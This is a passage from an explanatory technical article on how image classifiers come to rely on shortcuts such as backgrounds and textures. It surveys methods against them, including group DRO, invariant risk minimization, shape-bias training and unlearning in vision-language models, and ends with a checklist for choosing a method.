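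A has the better average, but its worst-group accuracy is 50%, compared with 88% for B. If all four groups were equally common in use, A would average 81.5% and B 90.5%.

Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, trains for the worst group directly. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all pictures. Group DRO instead solves

min over θ of [ max over groups g of (average loss on group g) ]

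where θ stands for the network's weights. At any point in training, only the group with the highest loss counts towards this objective.

This plan can fail if a large network memorises every training picture, because the loss is then close to zero in all groups and both objectives are satisfied. Sagawa and colleagues therefore prevented a perfect fit by either strongly penalising large weights or ending training early. These are their test results for a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds.

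| Setting | Ordinary: average | Ordinary: worst group | Group DRO: average | Group DRO: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Early stopping | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |

The restrictions made ordinary training much worse for the rare group. When a network can't fit every picture, the easiest way to lower its average loss is to get the 56 unusual ones wrong, which group DRO prevents. On celebrity faces, where the rare group was blond men, both objectives gave a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% under standard settings. With early stopping, group DRO reached 88.3%.

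Classifiers also generalise worse on small groups. With the strong penalty, accuracy on the smallest Waterbirds group was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training, compared with 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues propose adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant the developer tunes. A group of 56 pictures gets about C/7.5 and a group of 3,600 gets C/60, so training focuses more on the small group.

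*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) describes a method that takes less computation because it changes only the end of the network. The developer trains a network normally, freezes everything except the final layer, and refits that layer on a small set in which the groups are equally common. The background no longer predicts the bird in this set, so giving weight to the background doesn't help the final layer classify the birds.

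This can only work if the frozen layers contain the intended cue. They often do, as Hermann and colleagues found when they identified shapes from the internal responses of networks that classified mainly by texture. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, found something similar when they adjusted only the numbers that rescale and shift a network's internal responses, leaving its filters unchanged. Fitting these numbers to blurred pictures raised accuracy on them from 43.0% to 77.3%. Fitting them to stylized pictures raised the number of conflict images that the network classified by shape from 63 to 130 out of 400.

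Both methods remain standard points of comparison, but there are alternatives for people without group labels. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) is part of a line of work that aims to avoid group annotations. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) replaces them with edits that change a suspected shortcut without changing the label. When the program could choose from the exact edits that define each benchmark, it beat the group-label methods on Waterbirds and on UrbanCars, a set of car pictures with misleading backgrounds and objects. When it had to generate its own edits, it did better than ordinary training on five of six benchmarks but worse than with the exact edits. A good edit can therefore help more than group labels, but automatically generated edits don't yet do so reliably.

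### When the developer knows only where pictures came from

Invariant risk minimization, or IRM, needs no list of cues. It needs training pictures from several environments, such as different countries or hospitals, and looks for features that support the same best classifier in all of them. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) restates the definition of Arjovsky and colleagues. Let Φ turn a picture into features, let w turn features into a label, and let R_e be the average loss in environment e. The problem is then

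minimise Σ_e R_e(w ∘ Φ), such that w minimises R_e(· ∘ Φ) in every environment e

Solving this exactly is generally infeasible, because checking each Φ means solving another minimisation for every environment. The practical version fixes w at 1 and adds a penalty:

Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ × (slope of R_e(w × Φ) at w = 1)² ]

A slope of zero means that rescaling the features wouldn't lower the loss in that environment.

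In the cow and camel example, the labels are +1 for cows and −1 for camels. The ground matches the animal in 80% of pictures in country A and 90% in country B. The outline is hard to see, so it matches in only 75% of pictures in each country. A rule gives the score c × cue, where the cue is +1 or −1, and the loss is the squared error. The slope is 2c(c − m), where m is the share of matches minus the share of mismatches. For the ground, m is 0.6 in A and 0.8 in B, and for the outline it is 0.5 in both.

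| Rule | Average loss | Slope in A | Slope in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 × ground | 0.51 | 0.14 | −0.14 |
| 0.5 × outline | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

Ordinary training prefers the ground. With a large enough λ, the penalty makes the outline the better choice.

If a cue's link to the label holds across many countries, the link is more likely to come from the object itself. This is because moving between countries resembles an intervention on the background. It changes where animals stand but not how being a cow produces a cow's outline. But this inference can be wrong about both shortcuts and legitimate cues. A shortcut will look stable if every hospital marks its X-rays in the same way. And if the environments differ in how common each class is, the best use of a legitimate cue changes too, as it did for the wolves' grey coats, so the cue can look unstable.

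Several unstable cues can also combine into a stable one. Suppose a fence matches the animal in 90% of pictures in country A and 80% in country B, the ground matches it in 80% in A and 90% in B, and the two cues are independent for a given animal. A classifier that adds the two cues together and guesses when they disagree is right 85% of the time in both countries. It passes the stability test and is more accurate than the outline, but it would fail in a country without fences.

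*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020), by Rosenfeld and colleagues, analyses this weakness formally. In a linear model, IRM can prefer spurious features unless there are more environments than spurious features. With nonlinear features, on pictures unlike those it was trained on, IRM can behave like ordinary training, even though it was designed for such pictures. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* points out that the original guarantee also covers only linear features and requires sufficiently diverse environments.

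Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), who also co-wrote the original IRM paper, raise a practical objection in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. They compared nine training methods on seven image datasets, each drawn from several sources, and found that carefully tuned ordinary training performed as well as the best of the special methods. They also argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing among trained models. A validation set from the training countries will favour the model that uses the ground, while choosing by accuracy in the target country uses information the developer isn't supposed to have.

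IRM still helps explain what data from several sources can reveal, but it isn't a good default training method. It failed with two environments in Sauer and Geiger's digit experiments, so it is unlikely to help much when a developer has data from only two or three hospitals.

### Whether more shape bias makes a classifier robust

Geirhos and colleagues found that training a ResNet-50 on both stylized and ordinary pictures lowered its corruption error from 76.7 to 69.3, although the network had never seen the corruptions. They attributed the improvement to its greater use of shape, since rain or noise disturbs texture more than outlines. But stylizing also makes the training pictures far more varied, which could lower the error by itself.

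Mummadi and colleagues separated the two explanations. They trained ResNet-18s on 20 ImageNet classes, adding pictures that contained contours, painted styles or both. Edge maps, which show only contours, encourage the use of shape without adding styles. All the networks scored about 87% on undamaged photographs. The middle columns give answer counts on 100 conflict images.

| Pictures added in training | Shape answers | Texture answers | Accuracy on corrupted pictures |
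|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
| Stylized photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| Stylized edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8% |
| Stylized edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

Training on edge maps made the network classify by shape more often than training on stylized photographs did, but the network became slightly worse on corrupted pictures. The most robust network had a fairly weak preference for shape. Taking styles from other photographs in the same dataset improved robustness almost as much as taking them from paintings. These results are strong evidence that the gain in robustness came from varied styles, not shape bias.

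Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, tested whether biases such as shape bias predict generalization across 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in their training. No single bias predicted performance on all their tests. Higher shape bias went with lower accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures, with no clear exceptions. On sketches and artistic pictures, the best of the networks trained against adversarial changes were those that balanced shape and texture, while among the other networks higher shape bias went with moderately better performance. These correlations can't show what raising shape bias in a given network would do, but they make the shape-bias score a poor target.

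The highest scores since then come from changing the order in which a network sees detail. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, trained networks on pictures filtered to resemble human sight from birth to the age of 25. Early in training, three filters are strong:

- Blur imitates poor acuity. A newborn's sight corresponds to a blur with a standard deviation of 4 pixels on a picture 100 pixels wide.
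- A contrast filter removes every spatial frequency, or level of detail, whose signal is weaker than a threshold. The threshold falls with age.
- A colour filter mixes the picture with its greyscale version, using (1 − S) × grey + S × colour, where S rises from 0 to 1.

Training lasts 300 epochs (passes through the data). Each epoch represents one, two or four months of life, so the simulated child reaches age 25 after 300, 150 or 75 epochs, respectively. All tests use sharp pictures.

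On a collection of 1.5 million pictures, an ordinary ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 63.0%. The four-month schedule raised these to 0.70 and 65.0%. The two-month schedule gave 0.83 but cost 4.3 points of accuracy, and the one-month schedule reached 0.90. (These are medians over the 16 categories, so they aren't exactly comparable with the earlier percentages.)

The contrast filter had the largest effect on shape bias. In a smaller experiment, it gave a shape bias of 0.73 on its own, compared with 0.41 for blur alone and 0.85 for all three filters together. Shape bias was lower when the same stages were shown in random order than in order of age, so the schedule's effect does not come only from adding varied pictures.

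Lu and colleagues also tested whether the networks could recognise large abstract shapes hidden in scenes, such as a cat formed by the buildings of a city. The ordinary ResNet-50 named the shape in 8.7% of pictures, one trained on stylized pictures in 14.3%, and the one-month version in 36.2%. The stylized network also had a high shape bias but did poorly, so the one-month version's result supports a real change in how it uses shape. But a network that ignores fine detail may recognise large patterns more easily anyway, and 36.2% is still low.

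The two-month version was about twice as accurate as the ordinary network on pictures heavily degraded by noise, blur or bad weather. This doesn't settle the dispute about shape, because training on blurred and low-contrast pictures may have helped the network directly, just as varied styles did in the edge-map experiment.

*The Shape of Events* (2026) also reports a trade-off. It trained a network partly to imitate another that had learned from an event camera, which records only changes in brightness. Shape bias rose, and accuracy on greyscale pictures went from 62.4% to 64.6%, but accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 73.9% to 69.7%. The network became more robust to heavy JPEG compression and less robust to heavy pixelation. A developer who wants robustness to a particular kind of damage should therefore train and test for that damage, and treat shape bias as a separate measurement.

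### Why fixing one shortcut can strengthen another

UrbanCars comes from Li and colleagues (2023), who found that reducing reliance on one shortcut could increase reliance on another. They called this the Whac-A-Mole effect. Alavi explains it with a model in which every cue votes for a label. If a cue matches the label in a share ρ of the training pictures, its vote has the strength

s = log(ρ / (1 − ρ))

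In a hypothetical version of UrbanCars, the car's shape matches the label in 88% of pictures, the background in 82%, and a second object, such as a traffic light, in 95%. The classifier gives these cues weights of 2.0, 1.5 and 2.9. It labels a picture correctly if the cues that match the label have a greater total weight than those that don't. The developer then trains it with random backgrounds, which reduces the background's weight to zero.

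| What conflicts with the car | Balance of votes before | Balance after |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.4 | 4.9 |
| Background | 3.4 | 4.9 |
| Second object | 0.6 | −0.9 |
| Both | −2.4 | −0.9 |

The network used to label pictures with a misleading object correctly because the background happened to help, but it now gets them wrong. A test of the object cue alone would show this as a new failure, even though the network hasn't learned to give the object more weight. The worst balance still improved from −2.4 to −0.9, and in this model covering another shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy.

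The order of repairs matters too. Randomising the second object first would have left the shape with 2.0 votes against 1.5 for the background, so the classifier would have labelled every group correctly. A developer only has to remove enough shortcuts for the intended cue to outweigh the rest.

Simulations of the linear model produced 98.4% of the predicted losses when every training picture was edited, but only 35% when half were edited. Alavi reports the same signs in deep networks, though the cues' contributions need not simply add up there as they do in a linear model.

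Editing can also make labels wrong, as when a program replaces a background and accidentally turns a city car into a country car. In the example, once the developer has randomised the second object, up to about 8% of edits can contain such mistakes before the worst group fails. Randomising the background as well raises that limit to 50%. Networks that fit clean training data perfectly can fail with far fewer bad edits. In one simulation, a single bad edit among 1,000 pictures reduced worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 training steps.

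### Unlearning in vision-language models

A vision-language model has usually learned its associations before a developer gets hold of it, so recent methods try to remove them afterwards. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a system called PURGE. In its most successful version, a language model suggests objects and scenes that tend to accompany a target, and a detector looks for them in photographs. Pictures that contain the target without these companions go into a set to retain. Pictures that contain the companions without the target go into a set to forget. Fine-tuning then minimises

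loss on the retain set + λ × penalty on the forget set

The penalty grows with the probability that the model answers "yes" when asked whether the missing object is there. The preferred form compares this probability with the original model's, so the penalty affects training less once "yes" has become much less likely than it was in the original model.

The researchers tested it on CLIP with Waterbirds.

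| Training of CLIP | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.8% | 44.9% |
| Ordinary training | 93.5% | 54.4% |
| Group DRO | 83.3% | 73.7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on PURGE's data | 81.3% | 77.1% |
| PURGE | 90.9% | 79.6% |

Most of the gain for the worst group seems to come from the data, because ordinary fine-tuning on that data already reached 77.1% accuracy. Unlearning raised the worst group's accuracy by another 2.5 points and kept average accuracy almost 10 points higher than fine-tuning did.

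To test models that answer in words, the researchers removed the object from each picture and left its usual surroundings. LLaVA-1.6-7B, an open model, reported the missing object in 56% to 65% of pictures before unlearning and in 12% to 23% after. On a separate test of whether objects were present, its share of "yes" answers rose from 37.3% to 48.1% and its accuracy from 67.2% to 98.1%, so it was not simply answering "no" to everything.

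On 2,400 questions about pictures with misleading cues, unlearning corrected 464 wrong answers and made 18 correct ones wrong. The new errors mainly involved small, distant or partly hidden objects, for which context can be useful evidence. The size of the overall gain is uncertain because the paper gives the improved model's accuracy on this benchmark as 71.9% in one place and 78.3% in another. The method also depends on the detector and on a person or language model suggesting the right companions.

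Adding language to the training of an ordinary image network has achieved less. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), passing image features through a frozen part of a language model raised accuracy on images of waterbirds on land from 12.5% to 20.2%, a large relative gain that still left about four in five misclassified.

### Choosing a method and retesting every cue

The choice depends first on what the developer can supply.

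| Available information | Method to try first | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| A named cue and a reliable way to edit it | Randomise the cue during training | The edits damage the object, or another shortcut decides the label |
| Group labels for a small set | Retrain the last layer on equal groups | The earlier layers don't contain the intended cue |
| Group labels for all training pictures | Group DRO with early stopping or a strong penalty | The groups leave out an unknown cue |
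| Only the source of each picture | Careful ordinary training, with IRM as a comparison | A shortcut holds in every source |
| A trained vision-language model | Fine-tuning on pictures that separate object and context, with and without unlearning | The model loses useful context |

If none of these is available, the developer has to search for cues first. No training method can make up for the missing information, because two causal models can produce exactly the same training data yet differ in which cue is stable, according to a proof that Alavi cites.

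The work can then proceed in this order.

1. Before training, test the existing classifier on every cue on the list, including those that seem harmless. Record the accuracy for each group and each combination of conflicting cues.
2. Set aside one set of pictures for choosing between models and another for the final test. Choose by worst-group accuracy, with a minimum acceptable average.
3. Start with the shortcut that affects the output most, and train an ordinary network for equally long as a control.
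4. If the method uses edited pictures, have people check a random sample of each kind of edit. Finding no mistakes in 100 edits still allows a true rate of about 3%, at 95% confidence.
5. Repeat all the tests from the first step. For shape and texture, also measure sensitivity to each cue alone, as REFINED-BIAS does.
6. If another cue now causes errors, randomise both and train again. Don't undo the first repair just because one group got worse, since the worst group may have improved.
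7. Search the new classifier for unfamiliar cues. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) warns that standard evaluations mostly check known shortcuts, while removing those can push a model towards unknown ones.
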